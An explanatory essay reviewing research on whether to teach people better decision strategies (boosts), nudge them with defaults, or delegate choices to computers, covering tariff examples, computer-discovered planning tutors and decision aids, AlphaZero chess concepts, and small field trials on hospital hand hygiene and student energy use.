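# Teaching people to decide better or outsourcing their decisions to computers and policymakers

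## What teaching, nudging and delegating each change

There are two ways to help people who decide badly by their own standards, such as those who mean to save but do not, or who pay more than they need to for the same electricity. One is *teaching*, which covers any intervention that aims to leave the person able to decide better without further help. The other is to outsource part of the decision to a policymaker or a computer. A policymaker, or whoever else designs the form or the enrolment rule, can arrange the options so that most people end up with a good one. A computer can advise the person or make the choice outright.

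*Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2023) ties the choice between these routes to the cause of the error. If people decide badly because they use a poor *decision strategy*, meaning a procedure for what to look at, in what order, and when to stop, then teaching them a better one should be enough. But if the limits of human memory and calculation put a good decision out of reach, one could argue for handing crucial decisions partly to computers or policymakers. This is a useful starting point, though it leaves out at least one common case, people who know how to choose but never get round to it.

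### One tariff, several routes

In a hypothetical example, one household uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year and its neighbour uses 1,000. Both are on tariff A because neither has ever picked another.

| Tariff | Fixed charge per year | Price per kWh | Yearly cost at 3,000 kWh | Yearly cost at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £220 | 27p | £1,030 | £490 |
| B | £160 | 26p | £940 | £420 |
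| C | £250 | 22p | £910 | £470 |

Both are overpaying, but the best tariff is different for each. Tariff C is cheaper than B above 2,250 kWh a year, because saving 4p per unit then outweighs the extra £90 in fixed charges.

A teacher could show them how to work out the yearly cost of each tariff by multiplying their yearly use by the unit price and adding the fixed charge. Or the teacher could teach them a *heuristic*, a simple decision strategy that deliberately ignores some of the information, such as "Take the lowest unit price". Using this rule, the household correctly chooses C. The neighbour also chooses C and pays £20 a year less than before, but £50 more than on B.

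The regulator could skip the lesson and make C the *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Both homes then move to C without reading anything, and the neighbour again overpays by £50. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, describe this as the usual weakness of defaults, since one setting for everyone can help many people while harming a few. They suggest "smart defaults", where an algorithm infers the best option for each person from existing data about them. A supplier with the meter readings could put the neighbour on B, and the policymaker's approach would then be nearly the same as the computer's.

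A comparison website is a milder use of the computer. The household types in its yearly use and sees the tariffs ranked by cost. This is a *decision-support system*, in which the computer gives a prediction or recommendation and the person makes the final choice. If the site bases every ranking on 3,000 kWh, the neighbour will see C at the top and may well take it. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when it is wrong *automation bias*. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) distinguishes systems that show their recommendation upfront from systems that show only an explanation of which features weigh most. For the neighbour, that explanation might be a note that small users should look closely at the fixed charge.

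*Delegating* hands the whole choice to a computer, an institution or another person. Here the household authorises a service to move it to the cheapest tariff every year. The household saves money, and the arrangement takes almost no time. After several years, nobody in the house may remember how to read a tariff sheet. This is a small case of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine has taken over the work.

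Decision aids fall somewhere between teaching and delegating. A *decision aid* is instructions or information that people see while they decide, and that guides the choice without making it. For the tariff, it could be a card that tells the household to find its yearly use on the bill, then take C if it is above 2,250 kWh and B otherwise. The household still makes the choice, using the sound strategy on the card. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) distinguish aids from tutors by when people receive the help. Tutors train people to internalise a strategy and use it later on their own, whereas an aid displays the strategy during the decision. They argue for aids on the grounds that training on simple tasks rarely carries over to the harder problems of real life, so help should be available while people face those problems.

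Becker and colleagues also give two reasons to prefer either kind of help to delegation. They argue that humans will remain the final decision-makers in medicine and the courts for ethical reasons, and that many other decisions depend on personal values that only the person can supply. Neither reason matters much when choosing a tariff, unless the household cares where its electricity comes from, so delegation ought to look unusually good in this example.

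Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, ran a trial with about 50,000 customers who had been on their supplier's standard variable tariff for at least three years. It offered them a collectively negotiated deal with a simple way to switch. 22.4% changed tariff, and those who switched saved around £300 on average. Littlechild (2019) points out that customers could opt out of receiving the details, which only 0.1% did, but had to opt in to switch. The old tariff was still the default, so the trial did not test the effect of switching customers automatically.

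A comparison service alone led fewer people to switch. In another trial, Ofgem (2018) invited about 10,500 customers to an online service, and switching rose from around 2.6% to around 4.8%. Roughly 860 customers saw deals on the site, and 54 switched through it. The two trials differed in more than the form of help, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Still, a ranked list cannot help people who never open it. The UK government's *Energy retail* consultation later set out plans to test a real default, in which people who have not switched for a while move to a competitive new contract unless they refuse. Inaction remains expensive. Ingrams reports in *The energy price cap is increasing by 26%* that prices on British out-of-contract tariffs will go up by that amount on 1 January 2027.

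### Nudges and boosts

The word "nudge" comes from a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They start from *choice architecture*, the way someone arranges, words and presets other people's options. The book's definition, as quoted in *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2024), is that a *nudge* is any feature of this architecture that changes what people do in a foreseeable way, while leaving every option open and economic incentives much the same. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Making tariff C the default is a nudge only while leaving C is nearly free, so it would stop being one if there were a £100 exit fee. Thaler and Sunstein have since revised the book, but they say in a text published by Chicago Booth that the chapters on the basic framework have not changed much.

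*Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015) breaks the setting of a default into four steps. People face a choice, a choice architect marks one option as the default, the architect tells them so before they choose, and each person gets the option they picked, or the default if they picked nothing. One explanation for why so many end up with the default is inertia. Another is loss aversion. People treat the default as something they already own, so giving it up feels like a loss that outweighs the equivalent gain. Soll and colleagues add that people may read a default as expert advice. If so, the household that stays on C has drawn a reasonable inference about the regulator, and it seems odd to call this a flaw in its thinking.

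The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define the rival term, *boosts*, as "interventions that target competences rather than immediate behavior". The competence can be as narrow as a bookkeeping rule or as broad as statistical literacy. The aim of a boost has to be transparent because it works only if the person cooperates, and they may decline.

They compare nudges and boosts on seven dimensions, of which target, causal path and reversibility matter most for the cases here. A nudge targets behaviour, while a boost targets competence. Someone who nudges leaves people's habits of thought as they are and changes the surroundings, so the same inertia that kept the household on A now keeps it on C. Someone who boosts tries to change skills, knowledge, tools or the way information is presented, and behaviour then changes if the person wants it to. Behaviour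 should therefore return to what it was if the policymaker withdraws a nudge, whereas the improvement from a successful boost should persist after the boost ends.

This last criterion needs some care when applied to one-off choices with long consequences. Suppose the regulator abolishes the default rule a month after the household has moved to C. The household stays on C out of the same inertia, having learned nothing. The test therefore has to use a fresh decision, such as the one when the contract expires. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff mention a different exception: a nudge that acts on people daily may build a routine that lasts after the nudge is removed, and they are willing to say that such a nudge has become a boost.

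Some boosts are also hard to distinguish from nudges. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that short-term boosts, which improve performance only in the context where people receive them, largely overlap with what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as reminders, warnings and nutrition labels. Printing each tariff's yearly cost in pounds would qualify as both. The difference is sharp between defaults and similar nudges, which work without any effort from the person, and long-term boosts, which try to build a lasting skill.

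### Two views of human judgment

The two policies draw on two research programmes, both of which build on the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*. Simon argued that real people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, so they look for an option that is good enough.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the heuristics-and-biases programme in the early 1970s. They and their successors compared people's judgments with the rules of logic, probability theory and rational choice, and catalogued the ways people systematically depart from them. On their account, people cannot do the calculations these rules require, so they rely on heuristics, which usually work but produce predictable errors. Experts make many of the same errors, which suggests that experience does not eliminate them. If that is right, it makes sense to design around these errors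 instead of trying to train people out of them.

Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed Simon's ideas differently. They study *ecological rationality*, or how and why a strategy performs better than others in a particular environment, and hold that simple strategies succeed in environments that suit them. "Take the lowest unit price" works for homes that use more than 2,250 kWh a year but not for the neighbour's, so it makes little sense to call the rule rational or irrational in general. They also make the stronger claim that a simple rule can predict better than a complex model when data are scarce, because the complex model can fit chance features of its sample and then predict new cases poorly. This contradicts the common assumption that less effort always reduces accuracy.

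The two sides have argued most directly over base rates. Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a clinic where 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of patients with sepsis, 80% show certain symptoms, and so do 10% of patients without it. Researchers on heuristics and biases found that people given percentages like these tend to neglect the base rate, here 10%, when judging how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. Expressed as counts, 10 of 100 patients have sepsis and 8 of those show the symptoms, as do 9 of the other 90. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that students, patients, doctors and lawyers all reason better with counts. Presenting the counts is a short-term boost. Teaching people to convert percentages into counts themselves is a long-term one, and in one computerised tutorial the skill showed no drop after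 15 weeks. The two sides still disagree about how much of the original error comes from the mind and how much from the format.

Herzog and Hertwig attribute part of the pessimism to how the experiments were designed. In the 1950s and 1960s, experimenters tended to give people repeated tasks with feedback, and concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. The later programme relied on written scenarios that gave people little chance to learn. This criticism is fair, but it also raises a problem for boosting, because many real decisions resemble the written scenarios. People rarely choose a tariff, and they hardly ever get *outcome feedback*, which means being told after a decision what the right answer was. The yearly bill for tariff A, for example, does not show what tariff C would have cost.

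The description of nudging as a policy for incorrigible minds comes largely from its opponents, and Hertwig has contributed to the simple-heuristics programme, as he and Grüne-Yanoff disclose. His colleagues accept that heuristics can fail, for instance when the environment has changed or the information is confusing. Someone could accept everything Gigerenzer says about simple rules and still want a better default tariff. The evidence on nudges does not fully support either view. Herzog and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis that found no evidence for nudging in general after correcting for publication bias (the habit of publishing successes and shelving failures), but they accept that the evidence for defaults is robust. They also say that boosting requires people to be able and motivated to learn.

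### What to measure

An intervention can do well on one measure and badly on another, so each case needs the same six measures: the quality of the immediate decision, retention, transfer, cost, errors introduced, and the person's control over the result.

*Quality now* is the easiest to measure. For the tariff, it is how many pounds more than the cheapest option the household pays, and in a laboratory task it is usually a score relative to the best possible one. *Retention* is how much of an improvement remains after a delay or after the help has gone. *Transfer* is using a learned strategy on a different task from the one it was taught on, as when the household applies its tariff sum to a phone contract with a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte. Doing well on one of these measures does not guarantee doing well on the others. Soll and colleagues describe weather forecasters who, with training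 and prompt feedback, are well calibrated, so that events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. On topics outside their training, they do as poorly as anyone else. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, therefore used separate experiments to test people on the practised task, on a harder one, and on the harder one a day later.

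Computer advice also requires separating decision accuracy from learning, since a person can decide well with the machine and learn nothing from it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats accuracy and learning as two objectives and adapts the type of AI assistance to each.

Teaching, nudging and delegating take time and money from different people. A lesson takes an hour from every household, while a default requires some design work from the regulator and almost nothing from the households. Heindrich and colleagues score planning by the expected return of the plan minus a penalty for the time and computation spent on it. By that standard, a household that spends two evenings to save £30 may have decided badly even though it found the cheapest tariff.

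Errors introduced are mistakes that would not have happened without the help. If the neighbour had already found tariff B, a default that moved everyone to C would introduce an error, and so would a website with the wrong consumption figure. Soll and colleagues warn that statistical models are prone to such errors, because a model fitted to past data can badly mislead people once circumstances change.

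Control is the hardest to measure. It covers whether people can see what is influencing their choice, understand it and undo it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019), in *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, observe that noticing a default is different from understanding how it changes one's behaviour, so people can still fail to understand a nudge that is fully disclosed. Knowing who makes the final choice is therefore not enough to judge how much control people have. A household that tells its switching service to use only renewable suppliers, and can cancel at any time, arguably has more control over its tariff than one that is formally free to choose but has never noticed which tariff it is on.

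## Teaching people planning strategies that a computer discovered

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find a better strategy for the two tariffs. For most decisions, though, nobody knows which strategy would best serve a person with limited time and attention, and experts who design heuristics by hand can get them wrong. Falk Lieder, Frederick Callaway and their colleagues therefore have a computer search for the strategy and then teach people what it finds. Unlike an AI tutor for schoolwork, which covers material that teachers already know, this kind of tutor may teach a strategy that its designers didn't know until they ran the program.

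The search needs a definition of a good strategy. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) scores a strategy by the value of its decisions minus a penalty for the thinking needed to reach them. It calls the highest-scoring strategy that a person can carry out *resource-rational*.

### Planning as a series of paid clicks

A tutor cannot observe the planning people do in their heads. Callaway and colleagues make it observable with a computer game in which the player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Every location on the way carries a gain or loss of game money, which stays hidden until the player pays $1 to click on it. The player does all the clicking before the first move. Each click stands in for a thought about where a move would lead, so the order of the clicks shows how the person plans, separately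 from the path they choose.

Three routes leave the centre. Each passes through one second-step location and then forks, which gives six possible paths, each with a different final destination. The game draws each reward at random from four equally likely values.

| Step | Locations | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −4, −2, +2, +4 |
| Second | 3 | −8, −4, +4, +8 |
| Third | 6 | −48, −24, +24, +48 |

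The large numbers at the end imitate decisions whose distant consequences matter most. The example in the study is someone choosing between starting to write a paper and watching a YouTube video. The video is more pleasant now, but the paper matters more in a few months.

To find the best strategy for this game, Callaway and colleagues treat planning itself as a series of decisions. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each action changes the situation and brings a reward, and what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action. In their *metalevel* version the actions are steps of thinking. It has four parts:

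- The *beliefs* are what the player knows so far, meaning which rewards they have seen and what those were.
- The *computations* are the things the player can do next: click on any hidden location, or stop planning and move.
- The *transition model* gives the chance of each new belief after a computation. A click on a final destination, for instance, has one chance in four of revealing +48.
- The *reward function* charges $1 per click. When the player stops, it pays the expected total of the path that looks best at that point. Hidden locations count as zero, because their possible gains and losses balance out.

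A strategy is then a rule that picks a computation for every possible belief. To find the best rule, the researchers calculate how much each computation is worth in each state of belief:

Q(b, c) = E[ r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′) ]

Here b is the current belief, c is a computation, r is its immediate reward or cost, and b′ is the resulting belief. The maximum runs over every computation c′ the player could do next, and E is the average over everything the click might reveal. Q(b, c) is the value of doing c now and planning as well as possible afterwards.

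Suppose the player has seen five of the six final destinations, and the best is worth +24. If we ignore the nearer locations, stopping is worth 24. Clicking on the sixth destination costs 1 and has a one-in-four chance of turning the 24 into 48, so it is worth −1 + ¼ × 48 + ¾ × 24 = 29, and the player should click. If the best so far were +48, clicking could not improve on it and would be worth only 47, so the player should stop.

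The computer repeats this calculation for the whole game. It starts from beliefs in which nothing remains hidden, where the value is that of the best path, and works backwards to the beginning. Even this small web has more than 16 million possible beliefs.

### Why it pays to start at the end

The resulting strategy is short enough to teach in a few sentences. The player inspects the final destinations first and, if one is worth +48, goes there without looking at anything else. Otherwise, the player goes to the best final destination. If several tie for best, the player works backwards along their paths until one is ahead.

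The final step is worth checking because its rewards vary most. A player who looks only at the three first-step locations and takes the best one gains about 2.6 points there on average but loses 3 points for looking, and so does worse than someone who picks a path blindly. A player who instead checks the final destinations and stops at the first +48 reaches a destination worth 43.0 points on average.

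The player can reasonably stop at +48 without checking the earlier steps on that path, because they subtract at most 12 points. That leaves the path worth at least 36, while a path with an unknown ending is worth zero on average. Finding a second +48 would take about four more clicks, plus the clicks needed to compare the two routes, and would gain about four points on average.

Each final destination has a one-in-four chance of holding +48. The player always makes the first click, needs the second with probability ¾, the third with probability (¾)², and so on up to the sixth. These probabilities add up to about 3.3 clicks per round, plus a few more when there is a tie. Subtracting 3.3 from 43.0 leaves 39.7 points. Skirzyński and colleagues report 39.97 for the full optimal strategy, and the tie-breaking clicks account for the small difference.

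### Feedback on the thinking instead of the choice

The same values tell the tutor how bad each mistake is. The loss from a computation is the value of the best available one minus the value of the one the player chose:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

In the example above, stopping at +24 with one destination unseen loses 29 − 24 = 5 points. After a mistake, the tutor freezes the game for 2 + a × loss seconds and either highlights the locations the player should have clicked or indicates that no more clicks were needed. Callaway and colleagues set the constant a so that moving without planning leads to a 42-second wait. Skipping planning loses about 40 points in this game, so a is about 1 and each lost point adds about a second. The player who stops at +24 waits about 7 seconds. A pointless click loses at most the $1 fee, because the player can still plan perfectly afterwards, so the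 wait is at most about 3 seconds.

The researchers call this *metacognitive feedback*, because it is about how people decide. They compared it with practice alone and with *action feedback*, which is only about what people chose, such as "You should have moved left". In the first experiment, 151 people played 10 practice rounds in one of the three conditions and then 20 test rounds without feedback. A score of 0 means doing no better than a random path, and 100 means doing as well as the optimal strategy. People who trained with metacognitive feedback scored 94.4, compared with 77.0 for practice alone and 73.5 for action feedback. The scores for this and the next four experiments were as follows.

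| Test | Metacognitive feedback | Action feedback | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practised game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A larger game, straight after training | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| A larger game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A game with equal spread at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, tutored people began with a final destination in 97.7% of test rounds, against about 65% in the other two groups. In a statistical analysis, this habit accounted for the whole gain. Many untrained people had evidently found the strategy themselves. Most people scored either very well or badly, and tutoring mainly moved people from the low scores to the high ones.

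Action feedback was a weak point of comparison in one respect, because it judged players' first move against the one they would have made if they had seen every reward. Someone who sensibly stopped at +48 could therefore be penalized because another route happened to be a few points better. The comparison is still relevant, since real outcomes can be just as misleading about the quality of a decision, but it does not show that every form of outcome feedback is useless.

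The second experiment tested transfer to a larger game, in which people planned a flight over five steps and paid $3 per click. The third used the same game a day after training. About 83% of participants came back for the second session, with similar dropout in all three groups. The tutored group still outperformed the other groups after a day, but Callaway and colleagues did not test longer delays in these experiments. The tutored group also scored higher than the one in the second experiment, but these were different people, so this does not mean that they improved overnight.

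In the fourth experiment, rewards were equally variable at every step and there was no simple rule to discover. The best strategy is to keep switching to whichever path looks most promising, with a complicated rule for when to stop. Tutoring still raised scores, but people used a strategy close to the optimal one only 16.8% of the time after tutoring, compared with 0.6% after practice alone. They seem to have learned something useful from the tutor, but not the strategy it was meant to teach.

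A sixth experiment, with 417 people, tested the two components of the tutor's feedback separately: delays, and information about what people should have done. People who got both scored 87.5, against 75.8 for those who got neither. Those who got only delays scored 77.7 and those who got only information scored 71.8, and neither score differed reliably from the score without feedback. The paper concludes that both components matter and that the delays are especially important. The scores support the first conclusion better than the second, since people who got only delays scored just 1.9 points higher than those who got no feedback.

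### How far the lesson travels

The fifth experiment was the hardest test of transfer. The researchers recruited 1,380 people, some of whom practised the spider game while others watched a video about planning. All of them then played a travel agent who looks up hotel prices to find a cheap road trip to any city with an airport. Hotels in cities with airports cost between $100 and $380, while the others cost between $130 and $145, so it again helps to check the final destinations first. Unlike players of the spider game, the travel agent types city names into a search engine, tries to keep costs low instead of collecting rewards, and works under time pressure.

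The benefit shrank to about 8 points over practice alone, a small effect (0.18 standard deviations). The tutored group did not do reliably better than the group that had received action feedback. Almost everyone in the tutored group had learned to plan backwards during training, yet they checked an airport hotel first in only 46% of the road-trip rounds, compared with 39% for the two other groups that had practised the game.

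Even this small effect came with a good deal of help. Between the two tasks, the experimenters told participants that the game was a metaphor for life and asked them to describe what they had learned and how they could use it to plan a road trip. People rarely get such a prompt before a real decision. Callaway and colleagues say the effect is probably an upper limit on what to expect outside the laboratory, partly because both tasks belonged to the same experiment.

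In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy in a new environment where it was not especially effective. Teaching a good strategy can therefore also introduce errors, when learners apply it in the wrong situation. The researchers want to solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world, and they suggest teaching people to recognise when a strategy is suitable.

They also propose avoiding the transfer problem by giving feedback during the real task. For example, the software that recruiters use to read applications could give them feedback on which details they inspect first, such as gender or qualifications. This makes sense, but if the software stays in place, it is unclear whether recruiters have learned anything.

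### Displaying the strategy during the choice

Decision aids avoid the transfer problem, but a computed strategy is a huge table of beliefs and clicks. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a program called AI-Interpret to turn it into something readable. They ran the optimal strategy 64 times and recorded every click. The program then groups similar clicks and looks for a short logical rule that reproduces them, built from simple properties such as "on the highest level" or "not yet seen". If no rule earns enough points, it discards the group of clicks that the rules describe worst and tries again. Finally, the researchers translated the rule by hand into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

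For the three-step game, this produced a flowchart that tells people to click on final destinations until they find a +48. It earns 98% of what the optimal strategy earns. In the game with equal spread at every step, the flowchart earns only about 75%, so a readable rule can earn much less than the optimal strategy.

People with the first flowchart reached 92% of the optimal score, compared with 83% for people without it. In the game with equal spread, the flowchart raised scores from 43% to 67% of the optimum, but people first had to learn its terms, and the session took 51 minutes on average. In another game, where the first step mattered most, the flowchart did not reliably improve scores, presumably because people already tend to look at immediate rewards first.

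In these experiments, people with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned one for their score. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people can follow the flowchart than of whether they would choose to. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts did better than action feedback, but the researchers did not compare them with the tutor that gives feedback on each click.

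Flowcharts are also slow to use, because a person has to think of a click and then check whether the flowchart allows it. Becker and colleagues replaced the flowchart's questions with instructions for what to do first and when to stop. In a comparison with 42 people, 85% of clicks followed the strategy with instructions, compared with 69% with a flowchart. Decisions took 21 seconds with instructions and 32 seconds with a flowchart.

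They then tested the instructions on two more realistic tasks with 109 people, who were free to ignore them. One was a version of the road trip. The other was a choice among three mortgages with different interest rates for the first year, the next five years and the 25 years after that. People could look at up to three of the nine rates. The instructions told them to start with the most distant rates and stop once they had seen all of those or found the lowest possible rate. The share of choices for the cheapest mortgage rose from 47% to 81%.

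On the road trip, the instructions raised the average score from 237 to 276 points. A randomly chosen person with the instructions would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The equivalent figure for the tutor, on its own version of the road trip, is roughly 55%. The two versions had different prices and rules, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that showing people the strategy when they make a choice works better than relying on them to remember it from a game.

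It is still unclear what happens when the aid is removed. Becker and colleagues did not test this and point out that people may have understood why the advice worked or may simply have obeyed it. Even with the instructions in red at the top of the screen, only about half of the clicks in the road-trip task followed the strategy.

### A tutor for choosing projects

Each click in the spider game reveals a reward exactly, but most decisions rely on less exact information. In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, Heindrich and Lieder (2024) studied a problem with unreliable information, based on the case of an Iranian financial institution that had to choose among five projects. Six experts could rate each project on six criteria, from economic effects to organisational readiness. The experts differed in reliability, each rating cost money, and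 the decision-maker could ask for at most five ratings.

Calculating the best strategy exactly is infeasible here because there are around 10¹⁴⁰ possible states of belief. The new algorithm therefore looks only one question ahead. For each possible question, it estimates how likely each rating is, how that rating would change the decision-maker's beliefs, and how much better the choice would be if the decision-maker had to choose immediately afterwards. It selects the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting the cost, and stops when no question has an expected gain greater than its cost.

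In the simple strategy that emerged, the decision-maker asks one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project on organisational readiness, which carries almost half the total weight. If the rating is below the maximum of five, they ask the same expert about another project. If it is a five, they ask the other reliable expert to rate it too, and choose the project if that rating is also a five.

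The researchers tested the tutor on 301 people. One group trained with it, another practised without feedback, and a third had a sham tutor that gave random feedback. The tutor began with two projects and a single question to choose, and worked up to five projects and nine possible questions. The researchers scored performance as the difference from an algorithm that asks random questions, divided by the spread between participants. The tutored group scored 0.33, and the other two groups scored close to zero.

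On the same problems, the algorithm scored 1.17, so people who had trained with it gained only slightly more than a quarter of its advantage over random questions. They learned the beginning of the strategy best, and 56% of their first questions were good, compared with 33% without a tutor. But when a project received a five, they asked for the second opinion in only 11% of cases, compared with 7% without a tutor. That is a poor result for a rule that fits into a few sentences, and it suggests that telling people the rule would have been worth trying. Heindrich and Lieder propose combining their algorithm with AI-Interpret to produce written recommendations.

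### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

All these studies taught ordinary people strategies tailored to human limits. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether the best human chess players could learn from a machine that had developed its knowledge without regard to people. The machine was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

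The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero by representing each one as a direction in the network's internal activity, preferring directions that involved as few components as possible. They also used the program's search through future moves, so that a concept could capture a plan as well as a feature of a single position. They kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that helped another AI system, which had not yet learned them, to solve a task.

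They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players first tried to solve positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concept. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to prepare to regroup on the other side of the board.

All four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. This is encouraging because they had to work out the idea from examples, without a verbal rule. But there were only four players, and grandmasters are among the people best equipped to see patterns in chess positions. They also improved on puzzles built around the concepts, which does not show that they won more games.

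Chess is an unusually good case for teaching because players may not consult a computer during a tournament game, while most decisions have no rule against using one.

### Why not let the computer decide?

A computer can discover a strategy only for a decision that someone has described to it. In the spider game, the researchers knew the possible rewards and their probabilities because they had chosen them. For the project choice, Heindrich and Lieder had to estimate each expert's reliability from past ratings, and they used rough figures of $10 million for the stakes and $5,000 for a consultation. They acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate such estimates have to be.

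Errors in the description of the problem carry over into the strategy. In the mortgage task, the plan with falling rates was always the cheapest, so looking at the last 25 years first was good advice. A household that expects to sell its home in five years should look at the early rates instead. Callaway and colleagues hope to make the method more robust by having the computer account for uncertainty about the problem. That would help when the numbers are uncertain, but it would help less when the designers have left out something that matters to the person.

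One objection to teaching people a well-described strategy is that the computer could follow it itself. The gain from this varies greatly between tasks. In the spider game, which people had practised, tutored people came within 6 points of the optimal strategy, so delegation would add little. In the project task, delegation would have more than tripled tutored people's advantage over asking random questions.

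Heindrich and Lieder answer that most chief executives are unlikely to let an AI choose their company's projects. This may well be true, but it does not show that the executives are right. Becker and colleagues give two stronger reasons for keeping people in charge, ethics and personal values. But the ethical argument only requires that a doctor or judge make the final decision, so it would also allow a system that recommends the next question to ask.

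The argument from personal values is also weaker than it appears. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of an investor who cares about returns, charges and how long the money is locked away. To compute a search strategy, the program needs a weight for each of these, such as 0.4 for returns and −0.3 for the lock-in period. The weights have to come from the investor, but once the program has them, it can also rank every product directly. Personal values are therefore not necessarily a reason to teach people how to search.

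The argument for teaching is more convincing when people cannot state their preferences in advance. Someone choosing a home may find out only during viewings that they mind a dark kitchen more than a long commute. No program can account for that preference before the buyer discovers it, but a lesson on which homes to visit first could still help. Teaching also has an advantage when the person already knows or can see the relevant facts, and entering them into a computer would take longer than making the decision.

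## Trials of nudges against boosts in hand hygiene and home electricity

The usual claim is that boosts keep working after the effects of nudges have faded. Laboratory games are a poor test of this because they show little about what people do at work or at home weeks later. Very few field studies have tried both on the same behaviour, and those are small.

### Posters on three hospital wards

Hospital rules require nurses to clean their hands in five situations, such as before and after touching a patient, and many studies find that staff do so less than half the time. In *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021) tested a nudge and a boost to address this problem in a Dutch hospital.

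The researchers first interviewed nurses and ward heads, who said that nurses found the hygiene protocol long and burdensome and wondered how much harm it did to skip it. The nudge addressed the burden with a poster that carried the line "In good hands" and presented hand-cleaning as a moment of care for the patient. The boost addressed the doubt by trying to improve nurses' understanding of risk. Its poster carried the line "Prevent infections", and the accompanying material expressed the risk as a count, stating that one in every twenty patients catches an infection in hospital. One ward got the nudge, another got the boost, and a third carried on as usual.

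An observer then followed individual nurses during busy hours and noted each moment when they should have cleaned their hands and whether they did. There were two rounds of observation before the posters went up, one while they were up, and one a week later, after the researchers had taken them down. The coefficients of the study's statistical model give these rates of compliance:

| Ward | First round before | Second round before | Posters up | A week later, posters gone |
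|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| Control | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

The nudge had the larger immediate effect and then lost 14 points, while the boost held steady, which seems to fit the theory. But the last round covered only 67 moments across the three wards combined, or about 22 per ward. At that sample size, the final gap between the boost and the nudge equals roughly one instance of a nurse cleaning her hands, and the nudge's decline equals about three.

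The result also depends on the baseline. After a week without posters, and after subtracting the change in the control ward, the nudge's effect was still about 5 points and the boost's about 7 when measured from the second round before the posters, or 19 and 28 when measured from the first. Neither effect was statistically significant by then in the model that compares all three wards. The evidence that the boost's effect lasted comes from analysing the boost ward on its own, and van Roekel and colleagues call it tentative.

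The biggest problem was that each condition had only one ward, and watching more nurses would not have solved it. The nudge ward cared for patients with stomach, bowel and liver disease, the boost ward handled brief day procedures, and the control ward was orthopaedic. Any effect of a new head nurse or a recent outbreak on one ward would have been indistinguishable from the effect of a poster. The observer was also visible to the nurses and could see which posters were up.

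It is debatable whether the boost was a boost. Nurses already knew that dirty hands spread infection, and 5% is not much harder to grasp than "one in twenty". In Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit*, the researchers concede that a nurse who reacted only to the words "Prevent infections" may have been responding to a nudge. Both posters also listed the same five moments for hand-cleaning. The trial therefore compared two messages aimed at different obstacles, and its results may reflect which obstacle mattered on which ward more than how boosts and nudges compare in general. Van Roekel and colleagues mention Bradt's earlier experiment on flood insurance, in which the boost did worse than the nudge.

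### Seven months in a student residence

Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff (2023), in *Boosting vs nudging sustainable energy consumption*, randomised individual residents of student housing, which avoided the problem of having one ward per condition. They also followed the residents for much longer, 29 weeks from November 2021 to June 2022.

All three groups could see their own energy use online and had access to energy-saving tips. The groups differed in how they got them:

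- The *information* group saw its consumption in a table and received a single list of links to tips.
- The *nudge* group saw its weekly consumption in a chart next to the average of the other participants. The researchers also invited these residents to pledge a 10% saving, and a progress bar showed how close they were.
- The *boost* group had the plain table, plus stickers on the cooker, the fridge and the bathroom door. Scanning a sticker with a phone brought up that week's tip for the appliance.

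Over the whole period, the boost group used 6.3% less electricity than the information group, and the nudge group used 20.4% more. These figures imply that the boost group used about 22% less than the nudge group. (The paper gives 26.6%, which appears to be the gap as a share of the information group's consumption.) The difference totalled about 3 megawatt-hours, enough to run two of the housing units for a year.

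The difference between the boost and nudge groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the information group. So the trial does not establish that the stickers saved any electricity compared with a list of links. Much of the difference between boost and nudge arose because the nudged residents used more electricity than the information group, which is odd because the nudge has cut consumption elsewhere.

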